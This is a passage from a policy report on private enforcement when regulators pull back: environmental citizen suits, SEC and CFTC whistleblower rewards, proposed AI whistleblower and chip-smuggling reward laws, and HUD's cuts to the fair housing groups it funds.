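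The present federal retreat is a harsher test of citizen suits. Reilly (2026) reports in *Watchdog* that the federal government filed 16 civil suits against polluters in 2025, compared with 67 in 2021 and 86 in 2017, the first years of the two previous presidential terms. Inside Climate News' *Under Trump, EPA's Enforcement of Environmental Laws Collapses, Report Finds* says that at least a third of the lawyers in the Justice Department's environment division left within a year. EPA replied that it was focused on "swift compliance", not "overzealous enforcement". In Beveridge & Diamond's *Maddie Boyer Weighs In on EPA and DOJ Enforcement Trends*, the defence lawyer Madeleine Boyer warns against drawing sweeping conclusions from one year. Her caution is reasonable for long-run trends, but a drop of three-quarters since 2021 is too large to be ordinary variation.

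In February 2025, Boyer, Reddy and Vitris predicted more citizen suits in *As EPA Backs Down, Expect Enviros To Step Up Citizen Suits* and told companies not to take much comfort from the federal retreat. Clients of Boyer's firm later received four notices within three weeks, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Fears of EPA Enforcement Dip Spurs Groups to Act as Legal Hounds*, and Frantz Ward's *Citizen Suits Surge Amid Regulatory Rollbacks* already describes a surge. These accounts come from law firms that sell advice on such suits. Nobody seems to have published a national count, and a lawyer at another firm told Bloomberg Tax that the increase was hard to quantify because many would-be plaintiffs were still gathering evidence.

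To replace the 51 federal suits lost between 2021 and 2025, citizen suits would have to rise by nearly two-thirds from the usual 80 a year. The Environmental Integrity Project (2026), the watchdog group that counted the federal suits, also found 3,001 facilities that EPA's database listed as in significant noncompliance with the Clean Water Act. At the old rate of about 50 suits a year under that act, private groups would need about 60 years to sue them all.

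### More suits do not have to mean less pollution

May (2003), a law professor who supports citizen suits, wrote that they "work" and had secured compliance by thousands of polluting facilities. Many of the plants that were sued surely did clean up, but some would have done so anyway, and a count of successful cases can't show which ones.

Counting suits can also miss compliance. A plant that fixes its equipment within the sixty-day notice period, or settles before the group files, never appears in court records. Most notices in Gardner's data never became suits, and each of those could mean a repaired plant, a private settlement or a threat that the group dropped. A rise in filings might even mean that companies had become less willing to fix violations after receiving notice.

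The evidence that penalties reduce pollution comes from fines. Resources' *Improving Clean Water Act Enforcement* describes two decades of studies in which plants discharged less for many months after a fine, and other plants, taking the fine as a warning, also discharged less. Private suits that end in a public penalty might have the same effect, but a quiet settlement warns fewer people. If private suits also displace fines, as Langpap and Shimshack found, more suits could in principle come with more pollution. Researchers could test the effect of suits on pollution directly by comparing the discharge reports of sued plants with those of similar plants before and after each suit.

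### What an outsider would need to prove a breach of an AI rule

The civil rights group NAACP is bringing a citizen suit against the AI company xAI over the gas turbines that power its data centres, but that case is about air pollution. For AI models themselves, the closest equivalents to discharge reports are the documents that frontier safety laws require. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it publishes, and to publish a report with each new model that summarises its risk assessments. The table compares these documents, and the incident reports that go to the state, with a discharge report.

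| | Discharge report | Safety framework and model report | Incident report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limit | The regulator, in a permit | The developer | The statute, by defining reportable incidents |
| What the public sees | Measured amounts, on a fixed schedule | General commitments and summaries, with redactions | Anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 |
| What would prove a breach | A number above the limit | Internal records of what the developer did | Evidence that an unreported incident took place |
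| Can an outsider sue? | Yes | No | No |

An outsider could already spot a few breaches of SB 53 from public files, such as a developer's failure to publish a framework or its release of a model without the required report. If legislators added a citizen suit and changed nothing else, groups would probably sue mostly over breaches like these, just as water groups bring the cases that discharge reports make easy. Such suits would keep developers publishing the required documents but would rarely reach dangerous conduct.

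To prove more, an outsider would need a published result to compare with a specific commitment. Suppose a framework promises a particular safeguard before release for any model that raises novices' success on a set of biology tasks by more than 20 percentage points, and the developer must publish the test, the model version, the result and the relevant dates. A reader could then see that a model raised success by 26 points in a test on March 3, went on sale on March 10 and did not get its safeguard until April 2. A reader could not check a bare statement that the developer assessed biological risk and found it acceptable.

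Missing incident reports are harder to detect because incidents have no schedule. When a plant skips a monthly report, the gap is visible, but a developer that hides an incident looks the same as one that had none. A partial remedy would be to make developers file a signed statement every month, even when they have nothing to report, and to publish the dates they discovered and reported each incident. A false "no incidents" statement would then itself be a breach, though proving it would still take evidence from an employee or an auditor.

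Fairness rules have a different gap. New York City makes employers publish how often their hiring tools select people of each sex and race, much like a discharge report, but sets no limit on the differences. An outsider can use the figures to start a discrimination claim, but a large difference doesn't by itself violate the audit law.

The water cases also suggest that enforcement would be patchy where violations are spread across many companies. Employers in every state use hiring software, for example, but most states would probably see few suits. Geography matters less for frontier safety because there are only a handful of developers, and a few capable groups could watch them all.

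Publishing a model's test results can be riskier than publishing zinc levels, because details of how the model helped with a biological weapon could help someone build one. The public version might have to give only the name of the test, the dates and whether the model crossed the threshold, with the full record going to an auditor.

A harder problem is that developers write their own limits. A factory can't loosen its permit when it expects to exceed it, but a developer can revise its framework as long as it publishes the change and gives a reason. If outsiders could sue over every broken promise, developers would have good reason to make fewer or vaguer promises. The Clean Water Act avoids this because a regulator sets the limits. For citizen suits to work on frontier safety, a public body would have to set at least the most important thresholds before it lost interest in enforcing them.

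## Reward programmes: agency records, surveys and case studies

An employee who can prove that a developer hid an incident may lose their job for reporting it. Reward programmes offer money to make up for that risk. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created two well-documented ones. The SEC runs one for securities fraud, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) runs the other for fraud and manipulation in futures and other derivatives.

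### From a tip to a payment

A whistleblower sends the SEC information it doesn't already have, before the SEC asks for it. Employees and outsiders both qualify, and a lawyer can file the tip for someone who wants to stay anonymous. If SEC staff find the tip useful, they open an investigation or add it to an existing one. When a case ends in sanctions above $1 million, the SEC posts a notice, and anyone who thinks their tip contributed has ninety days to claim an award. Successful claimants share 10 to 30 percent of the money the SEC collects.

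Insiders at Merrill Lynch revealed that the firm was using billions of dollars of its customers' money for its own trading. The firm settled for $415 million in 2016, and in 2018 the SEC awarded three whistleblowers $83 million, 20 percent of the settlement (Grunewald 2025, *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls*).

The exact share depends on how much the information helped and how the whistleblower behaved. Since late 2020 the SEC has normally paid the full 30 percent when it expects the award to stay under $5 million. The SEC reduced eight awards in fiscal year 2025 because the whistleblower had waited too long, and four because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Whistleblowers also bear the risk that the defendant won't pay. In one 2025 case the SEC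 granted an award to someone who had saved its staff a lot of time, but paid nothing because it had not collected any money.

### Few tips lead to an award

The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal year 2025, about 12,000 of them from two people. That leaves about 15,000 from everyone else, up from roughly 11,000 the year before. In the same year the SEC granted awards to 48 people in 31 cases and turned down 275 others, so about 15 percent of the people who received a final decision on a claim got an award. Excluding the tips from those two people, there was about one award for every 300 tips.

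These ratios are rough, because the 48 people sent their tips in earlier years and some people send several tips. Many tips also describe nothing illegal. Still, the SEC sometimes refuses an award for reasons unrelated to whether the tip was true, such as when the information never reached the enforcement staff or they didn't use it.

The table shows recent awards. The figures up to 2025 come from Wang (2026), *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*, and the 2026 figures come from Smoak (2026), *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*.

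| Fiscal year | People awarded | Total awards | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 68 | $600 million | $8.8 million |
| 2024 | 47 | $255 million | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | 48 | $60 million | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | 65 | $158 million | $2.4 million |

A typical award is much smaller than the average. The SEC had awarded $88 million in 2026 by August, and Wang found that nearly 90 percent went to three people, while 14 others received less than $500,000 each. The SEC denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. Smoak, whose law firm represents whistleblowers, thinks the agency has become stingier but still strongly supports the programme.

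SEC whistleblower awards more than doubled in 2026 while enforcement shrank. The SEC (2026) brought 348 enforcement actions that year and obtained orders for $1.095 billion, including $343 million in civil penalties. Law360's *SEC Reports Continued Decline In Enforcement Actions* reports a 22 percent drop in cases. These totals matter to whistleblowers because awards come out of the sanctions in cases the agency brings, although the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, says they are not the most telling measures of enforcement. The 2026 awards mostly reflect cases from earlier years, so a smaller caseload now would probably mean fewer awards later in the decade.

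### The award that strained the CFTC's fund

Both agencies pay awards from funds that they fill with penalties, so awards don't depend on Congress approving money each year. The SEC's fund takes in new penalties only while its balance is $300 million or less, and it held $318.5 million in September 2025. The CFTC's limit is $100 million, and penalties it collects while the balance is higher go to the Treasury. The CFTC's fund also pays the staff of its whistleblower office and of an office that teaches customers to avoid fraud.

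In 2021 the CFTC was preparing to award nearly $200 million to a single whistleblower, reportedly for help in investigating Deutsche Bank's rigging of interest-rate benchmarks. The award was based partly on penalties collected by other regulators, which never entered the CFTC's fund. Paying it could have emptied the fund and left the whistleblower office without money for salaries, which might have shut the office down.

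In July 2021 Congress let the CFTC set aside up to $10 million of its whistleblower fund in a separate account to pay for staff and customer education. A whistleblower award that the CFTC announced that October accounts for about half of the $390 million the agency had granted since 2014, going by the total in Phillips & Cohen's *CFTC's Whistleblower Program has Collected over $3.2 Billion since 2014*.

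Congress made the separate account temporary and has amended the law four times since. In September 2024 the National Law Review again reported a funding crisis. The CFTC acknowledged in a rulemaking document that the law forbids it to consider the fund's balance when it sets awards, so it can't protect the fund by cutting them and could only decide claims more slowly.

The U.S. Senate's *CFTC Whistleblower Protection and Program Improvement Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Senators Chuck Grassley and John Fetterman, would raise the limit to $300 million and make the separate account permanent. It would also give the CFTC a year to reach a preliminary decision on a claim and another year to issue a final one, with extensions for complex cases, so a whistleblower could still wait two years after the case ended.

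The CFTC granted only three award applications in fiscal year 2025, worth $4.6 million, but in September 2026 the whistleblower law firm Phillips & Cohen announced 15 CFTC awards worth over $158 million (Fuson (2026), in *CFTC Grants 15 Whistleblower Awards Totaling Over $158 Million*). Smoak gives the same total for the SEC's whole year, so one of the law firms may have confused the two agencies. If the CFTC figure is right, the awards equal about three-quarters of the $212.7 million that the agency's fund held a year earlier, according to Whistleblower Network News' *CFTC Whistleblower Awards See Significant Decline in FY2025*.

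### Whether rewards bring out more fraud

The best-known research on who exposes corporate fraud, published in 2010 by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, predates both programmes. It covered 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 percent of them, more than auditors (10 percent) or the SEC (7 percent). In health care, where the government pays many of the bills and employees can often bring qui tam suits, employees exposed 41 percent, compared with 14 percent in other industries.

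This suggests that money matters, though health care differs from other industries in more than its rewards. Billing records, for instance, may give employees unusually clear proof. Employees might also want to be paid because reporting can harm their careers. In 82 percent of the study's cases with a named employee, the person was fired, left under pressure or ended up with a very different job.

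Whistleblowers also seem to make enforcement more effective. A 2018 study by the accounting scholars Andrew Call, Gerald Martin, Nathan Sharp and Jaron Wilde compared enforcement actions over false financial statements with and without a whistleblower. When a whistleblower was involved, regulators began proceedings sooner, penalties were larger and prison sentences were longer. This could be because inside evidence strengthens a case, or because employees are more likely to report the worst frauds. Most of the cases also came before the SEC paid its first award in 2012, so the study is better evidence on whistleblowing than on rewards.

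Philip Berger and Heemin Lee came closer to testing the reward itself. Some companies already faced possible whistleblower suits under state laws because state pension funds owned their shares, so Dodd-Frank changed less for them. Compared with these companies, those newly exposed to whistleblower rewards became less likely to commit accounting fraud. The *Issue Brief* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that favours rewards, cites research of this kind as evidence that the SEC programme works but calls the programme's effect on lawbreaking "understudied".

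Estimates of how much money the programme has brought in deserve less weight. Grunewald calculates that whistleblowers have aided between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties, because the SEC has paid them $2.2 billion in awards of 10 to 30 percent. The arithmetic is sound, but the total can include cases where a tip only added a detail to an investigation already under way, so it doesn't show how much the SEC would have collected without the tips.

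### What moved thirty whistleblowers

Agencies keep whistleblowers' identities secret, so agency records contain little about whistleblowers' motives. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, therefore studied 30 public cases, drawn at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. For each case they spent between 90 minutes and three hours reading interviews, news reports and academic work, and recorded up to 58 facts. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and involve government agencies as well as companies.

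Where the sources left a point unclear, Beri and Baker gave a range. They found that 57 to 67 percent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, since 17 people certainly did and the record was unclear for another three. Between 20 and 30 percent lost their jobs unjustly, and at least four people received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of 43 to 57 percent and helped those of 17 to 30 percent.

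At least 87 percent seemed to have a moral motive and at least a third had a grudge. Only 27 percent, or eight people, had a financial motive. Five of the eight hoped for money from outside, such as a share of a fraud recovery, and five expected to gain within their own organisation, so two had both. Money may have been the only motive in just one case, that of Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud.

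This is weak evidence that rewards don't matter much, because only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them anything. All 30 also succeeded in exposing wrongdoing, so the sample includes no failed attempts. Suppose a hundred employees know about violations at their companies, and that ten would report them out of conscience and another fifteen only for a reward. Where no reward exists, a researcher who studies those who came forward will find that they all acted on principle, and will miss the fifteen whom a reward would have persuaded.

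Beri and Baker acknowledge this problem. They tried to reduce it by looking at colleagues who knew and stayed silent, but found little information about them. Their sample also favours famous people. Only 13 percent sought anonymity, and the true share is probably far higher, because people who stay anonymous rarely become famous. Retaliation may be overrepresented too, because a sacked whistleblower makes a better news story than one who keeps their job.

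The sample is also small. Even if it were unbiased, eight cases out of 30 would be consistent with a true share between about 12 and 46 percent.

Other evidence does support the finding about morals. In one study, whistleblowers who had sued drug companies under the False Claims Act, and so could expect a large payment, named integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives, though people have an obvious reason to describe themselves that way. Beri and Baker also cite a review of experiments, which found that rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing but gave conflicting results on whether money weakens moral motives. They think the benefits of paying outweigh the risks. They suggest giving AI whistleblowers more than 30 percent of the fines, unless the fines are very large, because these whistleblowers may be giving up unusually well-paid careers.

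### A reward for reporting smuggled AI chips

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would apply the SEC's model to the rules on exporting advanced AI chips, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office. House members had introduced their own version in December 2025, but the House had not yet approved the bill when the Senate voted.

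The *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025), as introduced in the U.S. Senate by Warner and Mike Rounds, would let a whistleblower whose information led to a fine receive 10 to 30 percent of the money collected. BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of an illegal sale, so a $100 million shipment could bring a $200 million fine and an award of $20 million to $60 million. Foreigners could claim too, which matters because most smuggling happens abroad. BIS would have sixty days to decide whether a report was credible and, if it was, to open an investigation, which it would normally have another 180 days to finish.

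Fines would pay for the whole scheme through a new Export Compliance Accountability Fund. The fund would cover awards and the review of tips, and BIS could spend the money on general enforcement only after paying all outstanding awards. IAPS calculates that BIS has collected a median of $29 million a year in penalties since 2011, so the fund could probably start operating within a year or two without new money from Congress.

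The CFTC's experience suggests checking what happens to money left in such a fund. The text as introduced sends any balance to the Treasury at the end of each fiscal year. If BIS collected a large fine in August and decided on the award the following spring, the money might already have gone to the Treasury. IAPS analysed a version that mentions pending awards in this provision, so the drafters may have fixed the problem.

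IAPS also worries that if BIS could spend fines on its own enforcement, it might seek unjustified penalties to raise its budget. IAPS would therefore limit the fund to awards and the cost of running the programme. This limit has a drawback, because more tips are of little use to an agency without the staff to follow them up. In June 2025, according to Grunewald, BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

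The most serious obstacle is collecting the fines. Much of the smuggling goes through small resellers in places such as Singapore and Malaysia, which may have no American assets to seize and too little money to pay a fine on that scale. An employee who reported such a company would risk a lot and might receive nothing, because the reward is 30 percent of the money collected. The scheme should work better against large server makers and distributors, many of which have headquarters in the United States.

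### Protection without payment

The chip bill covers exports and would pay nothing for a report that an AI model is dangerous. Lawmakers have so far offered people who make such reports protection from retaliation instead. The table compares the chip bill with the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Grassley introduced in 2025, and California's SB 53.

| | Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | California SB 53 |
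|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Passed the Senate in May 2026 | Bill in Congress | In force since January 2026 |
| What people can report | Breaches of export law | Breaches of federal law involving AI, and some serious dangers | Breaches of the act, and catastrophic dangers |
| Who qualifies | Almost anyone, including foreigners | Current and former employees, and contractors | Employees who handle critical safety risks |
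| Reward | 10 to 30 percent of the fine collected | None | None |
| Remedy for retaliation | Job back, double back pay, legal costs | Job back, double back pay, damages, legal costs | Lawsuit, with legal fees |

Whistleblower protection can be valuable even without rewards. In May 2024 news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, or else lose their vested shares. OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. The federal bill would make waivers of its protections unenforceable. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, consider this important because even a weak threat of a lawsuit can keep people quiet.

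But protection only limits a whistleblower's losses. The engineer in the earlier example stood to lose $1.2 million in pay. Double back pay might cover that after years in court, but it would not make reporting profitable, and it would not help someone whom other companies in a small industry quietly decline to hire.

The federal bill also has gaps, which Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) set out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The bill covers only violations of federal law, so it would not protect an employee for reporting a breach of California's or New York's frontier law. It may also fail to protect researchers at outside organisations that test models before release, since the developer doesn't employ them. Gitau and colleagues support the bill and want Congress to fix both problems.

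### Dangers that break no law, and fines too small to share

Reward programmes pay for reports of violations, and many of the things that worry AI employees may not be violations. Bullock and Arnold imagine a company whose own tests show that a new model can plan cyberattacks that would do tens of millions of dollars of damage. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to get around, publicly misdescribes the tests and releases the model. When Bullock and Arnold wrote in 2025, it was highly uncertain whether any of this was illegal.

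SB 53 now forbids frontier developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An attack that caused tens of millions of dollars in damage would not qualify unless it also killed or seriously injured more than 50 people. The federal bill has a lower threshold. It protects reports of any "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, health or national security, provided that the company failed to respond appropriately. Gitau and colleagues want to drop that condition because a company could cite almost any response, however weak, as a defence.

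A law can protect someone who reports a lawful danger, but there would be no fine from which to pay them a reward. A fine may also be too small to qualify for an award. Under the SEC's rules, this would be true of a first fine under the state frontier laws. Two early SEC cases over exaggerated claims about AI, in March 2024, ended in penalties of $225,000 and $175,000, so neither could have led to an award.

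Gitau and colleagues propose fines of up to 1 percent of worldwide revenue for companies that retaliate, or up to $50 million for a company with $5 billion in revenue. A 10 percent share of the maximum fine would be $5 million, enough to affect an engineer's decision about whether to report. But the fine would punish only the retaliation, not the original danger. To reward reports of the danger itself, legislators would have to raise the fines for hiding it or pay a fixed sum that doesn't depend on a fine.

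An AI reward programme would also need a rule on whether safety staff could collect awards. The chip bill normally denies awards to people who learned of a violation through certain compliance or internal audit jobs, unless they first reported it inside the company and waited 120 days, or had reason to fear serious financial harm or obstruction. The aim is to stop people from profiting by withholding what they are paid to find. Applying the same rule to AI safety testers would delay or deny awards to the people who know most about a model's dangers, and a model can go on sale well within 120 days.

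### When the agency does nothing with the tip

A relator can pursue a case alone if the Justice Department declines it, but a tipster cannot. A tipster who is refused an award by the SEC can appeal to a federal court, but cannot appeal to make the agency investigate. Even people who come forward often distrust the authorities. At least 40 percent of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample had doubted that anyone would act on their report.

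The chip bill's deadlines would do more to speed up a slow agency than to make an unwilling one act. Under the introduced text, the Commerce Secretary decides whether a report is credible, and could meet the sixty-day deadline by finding that it isn't. The Secretary could also bar people who repeatedly send reports that the department judges not credible. Awards are optional too, since the Secretary "may" pay them, whereas Dodd-Frank requires the SEC to pay anyone who meets the conditions.

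Grunewald suggests that Congress could authorise qui tam suits over export violations, alongside or instead of the reward programme. A tipster could then take the evidence to court if the Commerce Department did nothing.

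## What happened when HUD cut the groups it funds

Many fair housing groups pay their staff with HUD's money. Since early 2025 HUD has cancelled grants, held back new ones and tried to steer the money to other organisations, and the groups have sued over each move. This is the closest example of what happens when an agency turns against the enforcers it pays, although the evidence is far better on the money the groups lost than on the cases they could no longer pursue.

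### What HUD pays for

Congress started the Fair Housing Initiatives Program (FHIP) in 1987 as a $3 million pilot, with the Reagan administration's support, and made it permanent in 1992. It now gets $56 million a year. The groups' latest lawsuit, Massachusetts Fair Housing Center and National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), says that HUD's directory lists more than 150 recipients and that HUD made over 100 awards to 85 organisations from its 2024 budget.

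On average, 62 percent of the money has gone to enforcement grants, which pay experienced groups to take complaints, send out testers and bring cases. These grants usually run for three years and pay up to $425,000 a year. About a quarter has gone to public education, and most of the rest to starting new groups or strengthening small ones.

The groups handle about three-quarters of all housing discrimination complaints. The *2025 Fair Housing Trends Report* (Akinwumi, 2025) counts 23,957 complaints handled by the groups in 2024 and 1,566 handled by HUD. To replace the groups, HUD would have to add about fifteen times its own caseload. More than half of all complaints concerned disability.

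The National Fair Housing Alliance, the groups' own association, compiled these figures. It has a stake in them, since it has received about $8 million from the programme in the past five years and is suing HUD. The government's share comes from the agencies' own records, but the private count is more doubtful because 82 groups reported their own numbers. Even if half of the private complaints were removed, the groups would still have handled nearly 60 percent of the remaining total.

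### Cancelling grants

On February 27, 2025, HUD wrote to groups in 33 states to cancel 78 grants. The letters said the funding "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities", according to the National Association of Realtors' *Court Halts HUD's Fair Housing Cuts*. Two weeks later, four groups sued on behalf of all those affected. Their complaint, Massachusetts Fair Housing Center's *MFHC v. HUD Complaint* (2025), alleged that the cancellations were arbitrary and that the Department of Government Efficiency, the White House's cost-cutting team, had no legal authority to order them.

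On March 26, Judge Richard Stearns ordered HUD to restore the grants, but he withdrew the order on April 14. In between, the Supreme Court had let the government go ahead with cancelling education grants, reasoning that such disputes probably belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract claims against the government. That court can award money for a broken agreement but generally can't order an agency to restart a grant, which is little help to a group that has to pay its staff this month. In November 2025 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit returned the case to Stearns so that both sides could argue about which court should hear it. Its *Judgment* (2025) took no position on who was right.

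The National Fair Housing Alliance counts this episode as a win. Its press release on a later ruling, *Fair Housing Groups Nationwide Will Stay Open After Federal Court Ruling* (2026), says a federal court has stopped HUD three times. The first of those orders lasted nineteen days. However, the cancellations don't seem to have been permanent for every group. At least two of the four plaintiffs, the Massachusetts Fair Housing Center and the Fair Housing Council of South Texas, had multi-year HUD enforcement grants running in the summer of 2026.

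### Holding the money back

An agency can also do harm by failing to act. Congress gives HUD money for a limited time, and whatever HUD hasn't committed by the deadline goes back to the Treasury. In 2025 HUD stopped taking applications for new grants and negotiating the second and third years of existing ones, though it had only until September 30 to commit the money from the 2024 budget.

The alliance and a Tennessee group sued in June. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *National Fair Housing Alliance v. Department of Housing and Urban Development*, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan granted part of their request on July 28, covering new grants, and in August ordered HUD to commit the 2024 money before it lapsed. HUD did so, and the judge lifted the order in November because it had served its purpose. This was the groups' clearest win of the three disputes. The law required HUD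 to spend the money, so the judge could order it to comply without anyone having to argue about a cancelled agreement.

But winning took time, and the delays continued. In their 2026 complaint, the groups allege that by mid-July 2026 HUD still hadn't finalised all the awards it had announced the previous September. The White House budget office has to release money before an agency can spend it. It released the 2025 money on November 20, 2025, more than seven weeks after that fiscal year ended, and the 2026 money on July 28, 2026, almost six months after Congress approved it. These dates come from a letter to HUD's secretary published by the Office of Rep. Al Green (2026).

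The administration had asked Congress to give the programme nothing for 2026. Congress kept its funding at $56 million and, unusually, set minimum amounts for each kind of grant, including $40.5 million for enforcement.

### Rewriting the terms

On July 2, 2026 HUD invited applications for the 2025 and 2026 money on new terms. For the first time in the programme's history, it would award no enforcement or education grants from the 2025 money. It would spend $46 million on about five awards in the category meant for building up groups, and give $10 million to state and local agencies, which already have their own fund. The largest award would be worth $25 million. In the notice, HUD "strongly encourages" universities with law schools to apply for it and offers them extra points.

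Small groups could not realistically apply. By law, this type of award may not supply more than half of a recipient's budget in any year. The smallest award HUD expected to make was $5 million over two years, or $2.5 million a year, so an applicant needed a yearly budget of at least $5 million. Most fair housing groups run on between $400,000 and $2 million a year. Raymond (2026), in *US judge blocks Trump overhaul of funding for fair housing groups*, reported that over 100 groups stood to lose money.

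This kind of cap is sensible in itself, but it works badly for groups with little other money. HUD also applied it to enforcement grants paid from the 2026 budget, for which Congress had set no cap. In early 2025 the South Texas group had a budget of about $500,000, with 85 percent coming from HUD and about $75,000 from other sources. Under the cap it could accept no more than $75,000 from HUD, so its budget would fall by 70 percent, leaving it more independent but able to do very little.

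The scoring rules also favoured newcomers. Applicants could earn up to 100 points, plus up to four more if they were first-time applicants, law schools or public interest law firms. HUD could take off five for "risk", judged partly on news reports and on the applicant's conduct over the past five years. An established group that HUD considered risky could therefore start nine points behind a newcomer. The plaintiffs say that even applicants with near-perfect scores often lose.

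Applicants also had to write short essays, worth ten points each. One had to explain how the project would advance the priorities of an executive order against funding "gender ideology", illegal immigration and "illegal racial preferences". Another had to discuss whether a recent investigation opened by HUD's secretary fitted the applicant's own work. The plaintiffs say these investigations targeted public bodies with racial equity projects, so the essay asked groups to disown work HUD had once funded. HUD replied that the first essay only asked applicants about their commitment to follow the law.

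Finally, HUD changed the legal form of the large awards from grants to "cooperative agreements", which would have let it approve the work plan and everything the recipient proposed to produce. If that included test reports or draft complaints, HUD could have stopped a case against a landlord or a city before it began. HUD never used this power, because a judge threw out the notice before HUD made any awards.

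### HUD's reasons and the judge's answer

HUD called the changes a modernisation. It told the court that awarding grants had become "formulaic" and less competitive, that some activities had no basis in the law, and that the programme needed to deal with backlogs, new technology and kinds of discrimination that are harder to detect. It also pointed out that earlier notices had contained political preferences, such as the extra points applicants could earn in 2022 for work on climate change and environmental justice.

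HUD's objection is partly fair. The plaintiffs themselves describe enforcement grants as "akin to an entitlement program", and an alliance official told the court that groups which perform well "virtually always" get a new one. Near-automatic renewal makes it hard for a better newcomer to displace an established group. But it also protected the groups' independence, because they could annoy HUD without losing their income.

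But HUD's plan did not fit its reasons. Joun (2026), in *Memorandum of Decision*, asked how five awards could broaden participation in a programme that had been making more than a hundred, and found that HUD's explanation was a pretext. The judge also held that HUD had to justify the changes with reasons it gave at the time. HUD had relied mostly on a statement that an official signed five weeks later, after the groups had sued. In its July memorandum, HUD claimed that the effect on existing groups would be limited because most had years of funding left, but the plan set aside none of the 2025 money for those continuing grants.

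HUD's broadest argument was that courts could not review its choices. Congress had given it a lump sum for 2025, and the Supreme Court had held in *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993) that courts normally cannot review how an agency divides a lump sum. Joun answered that the statute in that case never mentioned the programme the agency had closed, whereas the Fair Housing Act names each kind of grant and who should receive it. If other courts agree, agencies will have much less room to cut funding for programmes that a statute describes in detail.

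The ruling is only a temporary order. To win it, the groups had to show they were likely to succeed, and at that stage the judge accepted their uncontested statements as true. Twelve days earlier, a federal judge in Rhode Island had struck down similar conditions on other HUD grants for lack of explanation, as Law360's *HUD Grant Conditions Void For Failing APA, Judge Rules* reports. Both rulings depended on how HUD had explained its decisions, so an agency that gave better written reasons might have more success with some of the same changes.

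### After the August order

Joun cancelled the notices for the 2025 money on August 26, 2026 and ordered HUD to divide it the same way it had divided the 2024 money. HUD had five weeks before the money lapsed. On September 1, the members of Congress who wrote to HUD knew of no step it had taken to comply, and said its public statements suggested it would appeal. Published accounts do not make clear whether HUD handed out the money in time.

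A similar but separate dispute concerns HUD grants for housing counselling, which helps people buy homes and avoid foreclosure. *US Judge blocks housing grant cuts while anti-DEI challenge proceeds* (Hood-Nuño, 2026) reports that on September 30 Judge Jia Cobb protected these grants by suspending the deadline on nearly $56 million of HUD money. Counselling was also part of a wider administration plan to cancel money that Congress had already approved, according to *Trump Administration Announces Plans to Cancel Nearly $1 Billion in Spending* (Johnson, 2026).

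The August 26 order also leaves in place the notices for the 2026 money. They exclude every group that won an enforcement grant from the 2023 or 2024 budgets, and the work they pay for would not start until July 2027. The plaintiffs have asked the court to cancel these notices too. Funding for 2027 is also unsettled. The chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee published a HUD spending bill in November (Johnson, 2026, *Appropriations Chair Collins Releases FY27 HUD Spending Bill Ahead of Thanksgiving Recess*), and Congress must extend current funding by December 11 to avoid a government shutdown.

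### The sums for one small group

The Massachusetts Fair Housing Center, for example, got roughly half of its budget of about $800,000 from a three-year enforcement grant worth $1,275,000, which ran out at the end of August 2026. Legal aid lawyers and advocates for homeless people founded the center in 1989 with one of the programme's first grants. It has eight full-time staff, serves around fifty clients at a time and gets about five new discrimination cases a week. HUD has rated its work "very good" or "excellent" on every grant that has closed since 2001.

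The example case in the economics section costs $80,000 and brings in $200,000 if the group wins. Under the dependence formula, if the centre received no HUD money, it would file when its chance of winning was better than 40 percent. With $400,000 a year at stake and a 10 percent added risk of losing it by filing, the centre would need a better than 60 percent chance. If the added risk were 30 percent or more, it would not file even if it were sure to win.

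The table gives that last figure for three groups. The budgets of the Texas and Idaho groups date from early 2025.

| Group | Yearly budget | Share from HUD | HUD money at stake in a year | Added risk at which even a sure win isn't worth filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts Fair Housing Center | $800,000 | About 50% | $400,000 | 30% |
| Fair Housing Council of South Texas | $500,000 | About 85% | $425,000 | 28% |
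| Intermountain Fair Housing Council (Idaho) | Just under $1 million | About 90% | Up to $900,000 | 13% |

These figures probably understate the pressure, because a group that loses an enforcement grant loses three years of funding, not one. For the Massachusetts centre, a one-in-ten risk of missing out on a new $1,275,000 grant is an expected loss of $127,500. With the $80,000 cost of the case, the total is $207,500, more than the case could bring in. A modest risk at renewal would therefore be enough to deter the centre from bringing the case. The centre told the court that losing HUD money would force it to lay off about half of its staff and stop taking new clients, and that it would probably close if it went without the money for two rounds.

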